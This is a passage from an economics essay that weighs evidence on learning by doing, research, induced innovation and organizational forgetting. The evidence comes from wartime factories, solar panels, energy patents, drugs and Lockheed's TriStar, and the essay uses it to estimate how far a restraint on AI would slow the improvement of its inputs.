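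But the study cannot show why costs fell. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly data on research spending for each product, so their measure of experience may include the effect of research that grew along with production. They also point out that wartime factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs. Many modern technologies improve through successive new designs, so the results may not apply to them.

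The time trend is also exogenous only in the narrow sense that it includes everything that lowered costs apart from making the product itself. The war effort may have caused some of this decline, for example if suppliers of parts and machine tools improved as their own orders grew. The researchers tested for this by adding total war production to the regression, but the results differed across datasets. A restraint on AI would affect a whole industry and its suppliers at once. If progress in one part of the industry helps the others, the restraint would slow the fall in costs by more than the experience effect for a single product suggests.

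The half-and-half split also depends on how fast experience grows, so it can differ between technologies. The contribution of experience is b times the growth rate of experience, which was extraordinarily high in the labor data. With the same estimates of a and b, but experience growing by 2% a month, hours would fall by about 2.6% a month and time would account for roughly 85% of that. The two rates are therefore a better starting point than the shares for applying the wartime results to another industry.

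### Machines, cutbacks and pressure

Labor hours can also fall because workers have more or better machines. The falling labor hours needed to build Liberty cargo ships had become a standard example of learning by doing. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) used National Archives records of the yards' investment in equipment and found that including it substantially changed the estimated rate of learning. According to Lafond and colleagues, Thompson found that earlier studies had largely overestimated learning, and that most of the gain in labor productivity came from the additional capital. Thompson also found that some of the gain came from building worse ships.

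The labor hours in the wartime study have the same weakness. Part of the two-thirds that Lafond and colleagues attribute to experience may be the effect of new machinery. The figure would then overstate learning, but it could still be a reasonable measure of what a restraint would prevent, because the yards and factories bought much of this equipment because of the war orders and would have bought less without them. The distinction between learning and machinery matters more when the restraint ends. A firm can buy machines quickly if suppliers have them ready, but it can only get production experience by producing.

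Production at Boeing's Seattle plant fits Wright's law less well than its steep learning curve suggests. Monthly output of B-17s peaked in March 1944, after which the plant began to cut back. Labor hours per airplane kept falling until August, but by December they had risen 39%. Cumulative production was still growing, so under Wright's law the hours should have kept falling. When Mishina added other explanatory variables to the learning curve, its exponent fell from 0.472 to 0.052, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

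Boeing was converting the plant to the larger B-29 during these months, which may have disrupted work on the B-17. Ford's armored car also kept getting cheaper to build after its output dropped, and Lafond and colleagues report that Mishina's finding does not hold generally in their data. Still, a plant may improve because it has to expand rather than because it has already made a lot of airplanes.

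*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) investigated this possibility with monthly records from 61 American aircraft plants, which made 83 models. Ilzetzki disagrees with Lafond and colleagues about how far the government ignored efficiency. Within a broad type of aircraft, such as fighters, he finds that officials sent orders to the plants they expected to deliver fastest. He also found clear signs in the traditional regressions that productivity growth brought plants more production, as well as the reverse.

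Ilzetzki solved this problem by using changes in demand unrelated to conditions at any particular plant. If commanders decided they needed more bombers and fewer fighters, orders tended to rise at bomber plants whether or not those plants were improving. For each model at each plant, he therefore used the national output of the same broad type of aircraft at all other plants to isolate changes in demand. He estimated that 1% more demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent at the average plant. His measure of productivity accounted for both labor and machinery, and for how intensively plants used their machines, so extra equipment or longer shifts should not explain the result. This is probably the best evidence from the war that demand itself makes producers more efficient.

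Plants that had been using their workers and machines most intensively at the start of the war had 60 to 100% more productivity growth in the year after a rise in demand. Ilzetzki argues that a plant with spare capacity can meet new orders by running more shifts, while a full plant has to find a better way of working. There is some evidence that busy plants with high demand were more likely to replace nearly handmade production with production lines. Busy plants also moved about 10% of their production hours to subcontractors within six months of a rise in demand, while plants with spare capacity did not. In the decade after the war, plants that had produced a lot also patented more, but only if they had been running close to capacity.

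If AI's suppliers behave in the same way, the effect of a restraint will depend on how far demand exceeded their capacity when it began. If the restraint left a previously full factory with idle machines, it would remove much of the incentive to raise productivity. If the restraint only shortened a long waiting list, the factory would stay full and its productivity could keep rising almost as fast as before.

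## Progress that does not depend on a technology's own use

The wartime factories made things that already had a buyer, whereas Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, studied 13 technologies that improved quickly before any firm produced them commercially. Wright's law cannot explain these gains, because there was no commercial experience to learn from.

The gains came from deliberate research. Funk returned to the study in *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, and attributed most of the gains to new materials that made better use of the physical effects behind each device. Smaller features and better manufacturing processes also helped. This sort of progress does not require making many units, because a laboratory can make a few devices from one compound, measure them, and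 try a different compound the next month.

Researchers learn by doing in a sense, since they build prototypes, and going from one prototype to a thousand is about ten doublings of experience. This learning does not require anyone to buy the prototypes, so it would continue under a rule against selling or using the product, unless the rule also closed the laboratories.

Funk and Magee picked technologies that had improved rapidly, so their study shows that fast progress without sales is possible but doesn't show how common it is. Lafond and colleagues think basic science and a firm's own research might remain the main sources of progress even after production begins.

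### What predicts a fast rate

Magee's group has used patents to study why some technologies improve far faster than others. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) sorted about five million US patents from 1976 to 2015 into 1,757 technologies and estimated how fast each one improves. Few technologies have long records of measured performance, so the researchers started from 30 that do. Among those 30, the best predictor of the improvement rate was the centrality of a technology's patents, meaning how often they lie on the chains of citations that link other patents. A central patent draws on many earlier inventions and contributes to many later ones.

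Leaving out a statistical correction, their equation is

K = e^(6.217·X − 4.974)

where K is the yearly rate of improvement and X is the average centrality of the technology's patents, on a scale from 0 to 1. A technology with an average centrality of 0.5 improves by about 15% a year on this equation, and one with 0.6 by about 29%.

The estimated rates of improvement range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal to 229% for software that manages computer networks. The average is 19%, but more than 60% of the technologies improve by less than 12.5% a year. The 20 fastest all involve software. Singh and colleagues suggest this is because programmers can change one module without disturbing the others, which fits McNerney and colleagues' model of design complexity.

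The number of patents in a technology, which roughly tracks research spending, explained only about 2% of the variation in improvement rates. Network management had 64,666 patents. A field of biotechnology that uses enzymes to make, detect and copy biological molecules had almost as many, 59,221, but its estimated improvement rate was 5.6% a year. Singh and colleagues conclude that a technology's improvement depends much more on what it borrows from other technologies and from science than on the effort people put into it. If they are right, restraining a single technology might hardly slow its improvement.

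The evidence for this is weaker than the number of patents makes it look. The rates are predictions, and researchers have rarely measured long-run performance in software, which has the highest predicted rates. Singh and colleagues calculated the rates from centrality, which they adjusted so that the size of a patent's official class could not affect it. They argue that a link between size and speed could still have appeared, because their technologies cut across those classes, but the method may have produced part of the weak correlation. It is also unclear what centrality measures. Technologies with central patents may improve quickly because they borrow a lot, or other fields may borrow from them because they improve quickly.

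Comparing technologies also can't show what would happen to one of them if its research stopped. Candles would probably improve slowly on any research budget, and network software might improve quickly on a modest one, but both could still slow down if firms halved those budgets.

### Solar panels

Solar panels allow a more direct test, because engineers know what goes into a panel and roughly what each part costs. *Beyond the learning curve* (Nemet, 2006) traced the fall in cost between the 1970s and the early 2000s to particular changes in panels and factories, and found that learning by doing had only a limited effect. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) extended this approach to 2012. The cost of a panel fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $1.08 per watt in 2012, in 2015 dollars.

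Their model adds up the costs of silicon, other materials and running the factory, then divides the total by the power of the panels that pass inspection. Factory costs include labor, electricity, maintenance and wear on equipment. In the model, these costs fall by 46% per panel when a factory becomes ten times larger.

It is harder to say how much each change contributed, because the changes multiply. Cheaper silicon saves less money once each panel needs less of it. Kavlak and colleagues dealt with this by valuing each change at a representative cost for the whole period. For a change in the price of silicon, the calculation is

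saving = C × ln(old price / new price)

C = (C1 − C2) / (ln C1 − ln C2)

where C1 and C2 are the cost of silicon per watt at the start and the end. This cost was $10.88 in 1980 and $0.56 in 2001, so C is $3.48. The price of silicon fell from $126 to $36 a kilogram over those years, and the logarithm of that ratio is 1.25. Cheaper silicon therefore saved about $4.40 per watt, out of a total fall of $25.

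Kavlak and colleagues then assigned each change to a cause. They counted it as research if it needed a laboratory or an experimental production line, and as learning by doing if it came in small steps from repeating routine production.

| Change | Share of cost decline, 1980–2012 | Share of cost decline, 2001–2012 | Assigned cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient panels | 23% | 12% | Research |
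| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 21% | 14% | Half research, half scale |
| Cheaper silicon | 16% | 3% | Chip industry to 2001, then scale |
| Less silicon per panel | 14% | 8% | Research |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% | Research |
| Larger factories | 11% | 36% | Scale |
| Fewer faulty products | 7% | 7% | Learning by doing |
| Other changes in factory costs | −4% | 4% | None |

Over the whole period, research accounts for 59% of the decline, economies of scale for 22% and learning by doing for 7%. The 7% figure depends on a judgment about which savings came from learning by doing. If learning by doing had produced all of the savings from larger wafers and from using less silicon, its share would be about a third.

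The share of the cost decline attributed to each cause also depends on the model. For solar modules from 1980 to 2001, Nemet attributed 46% of the decline to larger factories, while Kavlak and colleagues attributed 8%. Nemet assumed that all costs fall as factories grow, whereas Kavlak and colleagues assumed this only of non-material costs. Nemet also left out materials other than silicon.

The overall shares mostly reflect the years before 2001, when the industry was small and young, because they are calculated in dollars and $25 of the $28 decline came in those years. Cost fell by a factor of about seven from 1980 to 2001 and almost four from 2001 to 2012. In the later period, economies of scale mattered about as much as research.

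The 7% learning share is weak evidence against the claim that restraint slows the inputs to AI, because firms build larger factories only if they expect to sell more panels, and most private research has the same motive. Kavlak and colleagues assumed that private research produced half of the gains from research, roughly in line with its share of spending, and on that basis credited policies that enlarged the market with about 60% of the total decline in panel costs. If private research had achieved nothing, which they consider unlikely, the figure would still be roughly a third. They put the contribution of other industries at no more than 23%.

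The 60% is a rough estimate that assumes a dollar of private research lowered costs as much as a dollar of public research, and that the market prompted all of the private spending. In a later review, *Solar Photovoltaics*, Nemet finds that no single cause dominates. Still, the endogenous share of progress can be large even when learning by doing contributes very little.

### Exogenous to what?

A source of progress can change from exogenous to endogenous, as the price of silicon did for solar panels. Until the mid-2000s, solar manufacturers mostly used silicon wafers that chip makers had rejected, and benefited from what the chip industry had learned about growing and slicing silicon crystals. Chip makers used more than 80% of the world's purified silicon before 2000, so a ban on solar panels in 1990 would hardly have affected its price.

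Around 2006 the solar industry overtook chip makers as a buyer of silicon. The price surged, producers expanded quickly, and by 2012 about 90% of the supply went into solar cells. By then, a ban on solar panels would have eliminated most of the silicon producers' sales. AI developers also started out using another industry's product, graphics chips designed for games.

A time trend in the cost of one product can therefore include a lot of learning and research done elsewhere, as the trend in wartime costs may have. In a 1993 study of American factories, cited by Lafond and colleagues, Bahk and Gort found that the effect of calendar time disappeared or even reversed once they accounted for how new each plant's machinery was. Plants had apparently improved over the years because they bought better machines. For the buyers, that progress came with time, but the firms that built the machines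 may well have learned by building and selling them. In renewable energy, Söderholm and Sundqvist (2007) found that a time trend tended to absorb the effect of research.

In Singh and colleagues' equation, performance depends only on time, but they think the trend reflects science, borrowing from other technologies, growing production and the design of the product.

Whether a given technology's progress counts as exogenous thus depends on how much a restraint covers. Suppose a product improves by 10% a year. Its own production and sales cause three percentage points of this, the rest of its industry causes three, other industries cause two, and publicly funded science causes the last two. If a government restrains only this product, the endogenous share of its progress, s, is 0.3. If it restrains the whole industry, s is 0.6, and if it could restrain the other industries as well, s would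 be 0.8.

A country that does not use a technology can also benefit from progress driven by its use elsewhere. Policies in many countries enlarged the solar market, and MIT News, reporting on work by Kavlak and colleagues, described government efforts to grow markets around the world as critical. A country that had banned solar panels in 2001 and lifted the ban in 2012 could have bought them at about a quarter of the 2001 cost, as long as other countries had kept buying them. The progress would have been exogenous to that country, even though it depended largely on worldwide use.

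Knowledge can spread between countries as well as between products. Lafond and colleagues cite a 1994 study in which Irwin and Klenow found that makers of memory chips learned a lot from the production experience of firms in other countries. Evidence from American shipyards is more mixed. One study found that learning between yards could be quite important, depending on how the researchers measured it, and another found only a mild effect.

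In the example above, suppose a country with 40% of the world's industry stops all its production. The restraint then removes a fraction r = 0.4 of activity, and improvement slows from 10% to 7.6% a year. If firms abroad expand to serve the customers that the country's firms have lost, improvement may hardly slow at all. A narrow restraint in one country and a broad restraint across many could therefore affect the same input very differently, and a single estimate of s cannot describe both.

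### Research in the hope of sales

The market may still have influenced the 13 technologies that Funk and Magee studied, even though none was being produced commercially. Companies usually fund research before they have sales because they hope for sales later, as AI companies do when they train unreleased models. Such research would suffer most from a ban that firms expected to last.

Early research is the part of endogenous progress that a short restraint on use is least likely to slow. If a laboratory expects to have something to sell in eight years, a two-year ban on sales does not reduce the revenue it expects, provided it believes the ban will end on time. A firm that already sells the product loses two years of revenue, and with it some of the money that pays for research.

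Public research depends even less on sales. Kavlak and colleagues cite earlier work on energy patents, which found that public funding was the main influence on invention in the 1970s and 1980s and that growing markets became important later. Governments may fund research because they expect it to lead to an industry, but they can keep paying for it when there are no customers. During a restraint on AI, they could keep funding chip research in universities or cut it, and the restraint alone would not determine which they did.

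## Induced innovation: how prices and market size direct research

Firms fund much private research in the hope of future sales, but researchers still have to choose what to work on. Economists have long explained that choice by prices. In *The Theory of Wages*, Hicks (1932) asked why so many inventions saved labor and so few saved capital. He argued that a change in relative prices is "itself a spur to invention", and that the resulting inventions save whatever has become more expensive. In Europe that was labor, because capital had grown faster than labor for centuries. Hicks considered two other possible explanations but thought neither was enough: people may have noticed labor-saving machines more because these caused more social conflict, or the science of the previous two centuries may have happened to suit machinery.

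Hicks called these inventions induced and all others autonomous, which is close to the distinction between endogenous and exogenous progress. He divided induced inventions into those that are profitable only at the new prices and those that would have been profitable at the old prices too, but that nobody had looked for until prices changed. He suspected that the second kind was uncommon.

In *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960), the economist W. E. G. Salter objected that firms want to reduce total costs and do not care which cost they cut. If wages rise, a firm still gains as much from saving a dollar of fuel as a dollar of labor. Higher wages would therefore give it no particular reason to look for labor-saving inventions.

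Salter was right that a dollar saved on one input is worth the same as a dollar saved on another, but a firm choosing what to research has to compare how many dollars each line of research might save. Suppose a factory spends $3 million a year on wages and $1 million on fuel. A process that needs 10% less labor saves $300,000 a year, while one that needs 10% less fuel saves $100,000. If both are equally hard to invent, the firm should pursue the first. The reward for research into saving an input therefore depends on total spending on that input, which is its price multiplied by the quantity used.

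### The price effect and the market-size effect

In the model in *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002), inventors develop machines that work with one of two inputs, and they choose the input that promises more profit. The price effect draws them to the scarce input, because goods made with it sell for more. The market-size effect draws them to the abundant input, because more people can use a machine designed for it.

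When an input becomes scarcer, its price rises, which encourages research on technologies that use it, but firms also use less of it, which discourages that research. Which effect is larger depends on how easily firms can replace that input with another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the relative quantities of the two inputs that firms use when their relative price changes by 1%. Firms switch readily between the inputs if σ is above one and largely need both if it is below one.

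Let Q be the quantity of one input relative to the other, compared with its starting level. Before research has had time to respond, the input's relative price and relative spending on it are

relative price = Q^(−1/σ)

relative spending = Q^(1 − 1/σ)

Inventors then shift their work toward the input with the higher reward until neither direction pays better. In the simplest version of the model, where each new invention costs the same to develop however many came before, this gives

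relative productivity of the input = Q^(σ − 1)

relative price after research = Q^(σ − 2)

The table shows the effect of halving the supply of one input while the supply of the other stays the same, so that Q is 0.5. All figures are multiples of the starting level.

| | Easily replaced (σ = 2) | Needed together (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Relative price at first | 1.41 | 4 |
| Relative spending at first | 0.71 | 2 |
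| Relative productivity after research | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| Relative price after research | 1 | 2.83 |

In the first case, buyers switch away from the scarce input. Its price rises by only 41%, spending on it falls, and research moves to the abundant input. In the second case, buyers can't do without the scarce input, so its price quadruples and spending on it doubles. Research then goes into getting more out of each unit. Hicks's prediction therefore holds when σ is below one. When σ is exactly one, the two effects cancel out, so scarcity does not change the direction of research.

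Both cases occur in energy. In *Substitution Between Clean and Dirty Energy Inputs*, Papageorgiou, Saam and Schulte (2017) estimated from data on 26 countries that the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty energy is well above one. A power company can replace coal with wind, so a shortage of coal should favor research on wind turbines. But an air conditioner cannot run without electricity, so higher electricity prices should favor research on air conditioners that use less of it.

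In both columns of the table, research leaves the scarce input cheaper than it would otherwise have been. The lecture notes for MIT's *14.452 Economic Growth* state the general result that technology always shifts in favor of the input that has become relatively more plentiful. This holds even in the second case, where research makes the scarce input more productive. For example, if a workshop has twenty lathes and only ten operators, a device that lets one operator run two lathes makes the idle lathes valuable too.

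These formulas explain how research divides between two inputs, but not how much research there is in total. A restraint could change both the division and the total. When a study finds more research in one field after a price rise, the extra research may be new or may have moved from another field.

### Energy prices and patents

The oil crises of the 1970s were a good test of Hicks's idea, because energy prices rose sharply for reasons that had little to do with the state of energy research. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used American patents from 1970 to 1994. The 1999 working paper of the same title sorted patents into 22 energy technologies, half for supplying energy, such as solar power, and half for using less of it, such as recovering waste heat from factories. Popp dated each patent by its application date, which tracks research activity fairly closely,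 and left out patents held by foreigners and government agencies.

Some fields responded very quickly. Americans applied for 10 solar energy patents in 1972, 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975. The published study, which pooled 11 technologies, estimated that a lasting 10% rise in energy prices eventually raised their share of all patents by about 3.5%.

Popp assumed that firms predict future prices from past ones, and estimated that each year's price counts 0.829 times as much as the next year's. On this estimate, 17% of the full effect arrives in the first year, 31% within two years and 61% within five. A later review, *Lessons From Patents* (Popp 2003), gives a mean lag of 3.71 years and a median lag of 4.86. These two figures seem to be swapped, since a weight of 0.829 implies a median of about 3.7 years.

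Popp measured each field's share of patents rather than the number, to exclude general changes in how readily Americans patent their inventions. Domestic applications fell from 54,894 in 1971 to 31,548 in 1985, so a field with a constant number of patents would have increased its share by 74%. Because the estimate uses shares, it is good evidence that prices direct research, but it can't show whether they increase the total. The solar figures show that one field grew enormously, but not what the new solar inventors would otherwise have been working on.

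Ley, Stucki and Woerter studied 18 rich countries over 30 years. In their main estimates, energy prices that were 10% higher over the previous five years raised the number of green innovations by 3.4%, and the ratio of green to other innovations by 4.8%. The ratio can rise faster than the number of green innovations only if other innovations fall, here by about 1.3%. If green innovations made up less than about 28% of the total, the losses elsewhere would outweigh the gain. This calculation depends heavily on two separate estimates, either of which could be somewhat off, but it suggests that much of the extra green research displaced other research.

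The effect of high prices on innovation can also weaken while prices are still rising. Energy prices peaked in 1981, but patenting in most of Popp's technologies peaked in the late 1970s. Later inventors were also less likely to cite each successive energy patent. Popp takes this as a sign that the easier discoveries had been made and new patents offered less to build on. If so, each further year of research during a long period of scarcity yields less.

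Estimates of how research responds to prices can be badly wrong if they leave out useful earlier knowledge. When Popp replaced his measure of that knowledge with a simple time trend, higher energy prices appeared to reduce energy research. He also points to studies that used a time trend to represent technology itself. One covering American industry from 1958 to 1974, when energy was cheap, found that technology was making production use more energy. Studies with data from after the oil crises found the reverse. A trend from years of cheap and growing supply may therefore be a poor guide to what researchers will do under a restraint.

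In 13 energy-intensive industries, Popp attributes about a third of the fall in energy use after energy prices rise to new inventions. The rest came from firms using existing knowledge to replace energy with other inputs.

### Air conditioners, water heaters and cars

Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999), in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, studied products on sale rather than patents, many of which record ideas that never reach a shop. They took prices and specifications from decades of Sears catalogs, covering 735 room air conditioners, 275 central air conditioners and 415 gas water heaters. They compared each year's technology with energy prices three years earlier, because manufacturers take several years to redesign a product line.

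Their method separates three changes that could each make the average model more efficient. Technology may improve overall, so that a manufacturer can make a model that is both cheaper and more efficient. It may improve in a particular direction, so that extra efficiency adds less to a model's cost. Or manufacturers may offer a different selection of the models they already know how to make.

Newell and colleagues found that energy prices had no significant effect on the overall rate of improvement in room air conditioners, central air conditioners or water heaters. Prices did affect the direction of improvement in room air conditioners. In 1975, cutting a unit's energy use by 10% added about 4% to its cost, and a 10% rise in energy prices reduced that added cost by about a tenth. They found similar but less certain evidence for central air conditioners, and no such effect for water heaters.

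Engineers improved room air conditioners throughout the period from 1960 to 1990, but after energy prices rose they put more of the improvement into saving electricity. The average model became much cheaper and slightly more efficient between 1960 and 1980, then much more efficient and slightly cheaper between 1980 and 1990.

Newell and colleagues then estimated how much each cause contributed to the gain in efficiency after 1973. Their data on central air conditioners ended in 1988, before federal efficiency standards applied to them.

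| | Room air conditioners, 1973–1993 | Central air conditioners, 1973–1988 | Gas water heaters, 1973–1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain in efficiency | 29.7% | 58.9% | 11.2% |
| Share due to energy prices | 28% | 27% | 46% |
| Share due to efficiency standards | 24% | Not studied | 68% |
| Share due to neither | 43% | 62% | −10% |

The shares do not add up to 100% because the causes interact. Prices explain between a quarter and a half of the gain, but that includes changes in which models manufacturers chose to sell. For water heaters, where prices did not affect the technology, the whole price effect came from changes in which models were sold. Efficiency standards also seem to have worked mainly by removing the least efficient models from sale.

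The large share of progress in air conditioners that was due to neither cause is not necessarily exogenous. Newell and colleagues point out that it may include the effects of government-funded research and other things they could not measure. It would also include any research that manufacturers did simply because they expected to sell more air conditioners. The study therefore shows that higher energy prices redirected progress without speeding it up, but not how far progress depended on market size.

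In *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) classified car patents from 80 countries as clean (for example, electric or hybrid) or dirty (internal combustion engines). Firms that faced higher fuel prices, including tax, produced more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. These results suggest that at least some of the clean research replaced dirty research, but they do not show how the total amount of research changed.

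Aghion and colleagues also found that firms tended to continue in the direction they had already taken. A firm with many past clean patents was more likely to produce new ones, and it also benefited from clean research by others. A temporary price rise can therefore have lasting effects, because some firms will have built up knowledge in the new direction before prices fall again.

### Market size and new drugs

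Energy studies mostly test how prices affect innovation. To measure the effect of market size, economists need markets that grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to product quality. Otherwise, their estimates could have the kind of bias that Nordhaus found in learning curves.

Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used changes in the age makeup of the American population to estimate how market size affects the number of new drugs. Different age groups buy different drugs, so when a large generation reaches middle age, the potential market for drugs that middle-aged people take grows, regardless of what drug companies have invented. Comparing drug categories, they estimated that a 1% larger potential market led to roughly 5% more new non-generic drugs. Their 2003 working paper estimated an increase of 4 to 6% for all new drugs, including generics.

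This is a very strong response. If every drug cost the same to develop and companies just covered their costs, 1% more revenue would pay for about 1% more drugs. The later study *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* estimated a response of well under half a percent. At the average market size, one more new drug required about $1.8 billion of extra revenue over the life of the patents. The study suggests that a low figure is plausible if approval has become more expensive and companies have already found the easier drugs.

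The difference greatly changes the predicted effect of a restraint. If a market shrinks by 20%, a response of 5 implies about 67% fewer new products. A response of 0.5, which is still higher than the later study's estimate, implies only about 11% fewer. Both studies' estimates may be wrong for a sudden large cut, but the lower one is easier to reconcile with the cost of research.

Comparisons between categories can also exaggerate the effect of market size on total research. Suppose companies run 50 projects on heart drugs and 50 on skin drugs. The heart market grows, and they move ten projects from skin to heart. Heart research rises by 20% and skin research falls by 20%, so comparing the two suggests a strong response to market size, although the companies still run 100 projects. If the whole drug market had grown, moving projects between categories would not have increased total research.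 The companies would have had to hire more scientists, which takes longer and costs more.

The same reasoning applies when a market shrinks. Researchers who leave a field do not usually stop doing research. If a restraint covers one part of the AI industry, some of them will probably move to a part that it does not cover, and progress there may speed up. If it covers the whole industry, more of them have to leave AI, and they stop contributing to the inputs it depends on.

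### Smaller markets and scarcer inputs

A restraint on AI can shrink the market for an input and also make that input scarce. A cap on chip sales, for example, would slow chip research by reducing the revenue that funds it, but may speed up research on algorithms by giving developers a stronger reason to find ones that need fewer chips.

When an input becomes scarce, research on saving it can increase even if the total research budget falls. Suppose an industry spends $100 million a year on research, including $20 million on saving one input. A restraint makes that input scarce and also cuts sales, so the budget falls to $80 million. If firms now spend 30% of the budget on saving the input, that research grows by 20%, to $24 million, while all other research falls by 30%, to $56 million. Research on saving the input grows whenever its share of the $80 million budget exceeds 25%.

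If the budget halved, the share would have to rise above 40%. So broad restraints that destroy most of the market are much less likely to speed up any kind of research than narrow ones that limit a single input and leave sales intact. The size of the shift also depends on how easily developers can replace the restricted input. If they can replace it easily, research should move from that input to its substitute.

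A shortage caused by a rule also gives inventors different incentives than the oil shocks did. When oil became expensive, inventors could profit both by saving energy and by supplying more of it, and Popp found research of both kinds. When a government caps sales of a product, its makers cannot earn more by finding ways to produce more of it. They could still profit from making each unit cheaper to produce, or from making it better if the cap limits only the number of units. Users have a strong reason to use less of the product whether a price shock or a cap makes it scarce.

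The wording of a rule can also redirect research in other ways. Before 1990, American law required most new coal power plants to install scrubbers that removed 90% of their sulfur dioxide. Popp found that inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulfur, because nobody gained anything from going beyond 90%. The Clean Air Act of 1990 then introduced tradable pollution permits, which let plants choose how to cut emissions and sell any permits they did not need. Inventors produced fewer scrubber patents after that, so a patent count alone would have suggested that progress had slowed, but scrubbers began to remove more sulfur. In 1995 power companies installed 11 scrubbers that removed at least 95%.

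Like research aimed at future sales, research on saving a scarce input depends on how long firms expect the restraint to last. If AI developers responded to higher input prices at the pace Popp estimated for energy, a two-year restraint would produce less than a third of the eventual shift in research. But the firms he studied had to guess from past prices whether energy would stay expensive, whereas a government can announce a restraint and its end date in advance. Researchers can move fast when they see a reason to. The number of solar patents tripled within a year of the first oil shock and had risen twentyfold by 1975.

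Some of what developers find during a restraint would stay useful after it ended. Hicks's first kind of invention is worth using only while an input is expensive, but his second kind would have been worth using all along. An algorithm that gives the same result with half as many chips belongs to the second kind, because a developer with plenty of chips could use it to get twice as much done. Any such algorithms that developers found during a chip shortage would add to the overhang when the shortage ended.

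## What is lost when production falls or stops

A restraint can also cause an industry to lose some of the knowledge it already has, which economists call organizational forgetting. Skilled workers retire or take other jobs, and suppliers that have lost their main customer close or make something else. Drawings and manuals survive, but they leave out much of what people learned on the job, such as which machine drifts out of adjustment in hot weather. A firm that restarts production a few years later has to relearn much of this.

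Wright's law cannot describe it, because cumulative production never falls. Economists who study forgetting instead use a stock of experience that shrinks by a fixed fraction each month:

E_t = δ · E_(t−1) + q_(t−1)

Here E_t is the stock of experience in month t, q_(t−1) is the number of units the firm made the month before, and δ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. If δ is one, the firm loses no experience and E_t is cumulative production.

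Suppose a factory makes 10 units a month and δ is 0.96. Its experience settles at 250 units, because at that level it loses 10 units' worth a month and gains 10. If the factory closes for a year, its experience falls to 250 × 0.96^12, or about 153. With the typical exponent b of 0.32, the first units after it reopens cost 17% more than the last ones before it closed. If it then makes 10 units a month again, it takes about 17 months to regain half of the lost experience.

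Forgetting also matters when a rule reduces output without stopping it. Under Wright's law, halving output only slows the fall in cost. With forgetting, the factory's experience would gradually fall from 250 to 125 and its unit cost would rise by 25%. The formula g × (1 − s × r) doesn't allow for this, because in it a restraint can at most stop an input from improving.

### Lockheed's airliner

In 1990, Linda Argote and Dennis Epple reviewed the evidence on learning curves. Some organizations became much more productive with experience, while others learned little or nothing. Argote and Epple named forgetting as one reason for the difference, along with staff turnover, economies of scale and knowledge from other products and organizations. They also thought forgetting might explain the rising cost of the L-1011 TriStar, an airliner that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984.

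Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, tested this idea with Lockheed's records of the labor used on each plane. Military output is usually too steady to reveal forgetting, but Lockheed's ranged from 4 to 42 planes a year as airlines did better or worse. Labor hours per plane fell by about 30% with each doubling of output over the first 112 planes. The 112th took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Hours then rose, peaking with the 181st plane in March 1980.

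By then output had recovered from a slump. Hours per plane were highest when Lockheed was expanding again and had to train people. If the company had merely kept underused workers on its payroll, hours per plane should have been highest when output was lowest. Lockheed's contract with the machinists' union added to the training problem by requiring it to fill vacancies from within whenever possible, so a single opening could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar jobs.

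Benkard estimated that Lockheed kept 96% of its experience from month to month, which leaves 61% after a year. A learning curve that allowed for forgetting accounted for more than three-quarters of the variation in labor hours that the ordinary curve left unexplained. When Lockheed introduced a version of the plane with a shorter fuselage, only about 70% of its earlier experience applied, so the first one took about 25% more labor than another plane of the old type would have.

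If experience fades, cost depends on how fast units are produced as well as how many have been produced. Benkard calculated that building a single version at 40 planes a year instead of 20 would have cut Lockheed's average labor per plane by 13%, even with the same total number of planes.

### How fast experience fades

Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argue that forgetting played a much smaller part at Lockheed than studies like Benkard's suggest, because those studies left out ordinary disruptions. Two of the three had worked on aircraft costs at McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed's competitor. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, reports that they compared costs before and after strikes at both companies and found that costs rose slightly, then soon returned to normal. Parts shortages, strikes and airlines' demands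 for spares taken from unfinished planes explained the costs of McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 very well. Accounting for the same factors at Lockheed reduced the estimated role of forgetting there too, although the researchers had to use a substitute for direct data on Lockheed's parts shortages.

Strikes are a poor guide to the effects of a long restraint, however, because strikers come back, and supervisors and managers keep production going until they do. Over several years, a firm would lose many of its managers too. Parts shortages may also be a delayed effect of a slump, if suppliers cut their capacity when orders fell and could not restore it quickly.

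Estimates for the wartime shipyards vary even more. Hidalgo, quoted in the blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, reports that Argote and two colleagues put the loss of knowledge at 15 to 25% a month and that Thompson later reduced the estimate to 3 to 6%. Hidalgo concludes that an idle shipyard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is correct at 6% a month, but at 3% it would take nearly two years. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, accepts that the rate "may well be zero".

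The table shows what these rates would mean for a factory that stops completely, assuming b is 0.32. Costs are multiples of the cost just before the factory stopped.

| Experience lost per month | Left after one year | Left after three years | Cost on restarting after one year | Cost on restarting after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 3% | 69% | 33% | 1.12 | 1.42 |
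| 4% | 61% | 23% | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| 6% | 48% | 11% | 1.27 | 2.04 |
| 15% | 14% | 0.3% | 1.87 | 6.50 |

The estimated setback from a one-year pause is fairly modest at all but the highest rate. Over three years, the estimate depends heavily on the choice of rate, and the formula itself becomes doubtful because it assumes that all experience is lost at the same rate. A better factory layout or an improved tool should outlast workers' skill in using it.

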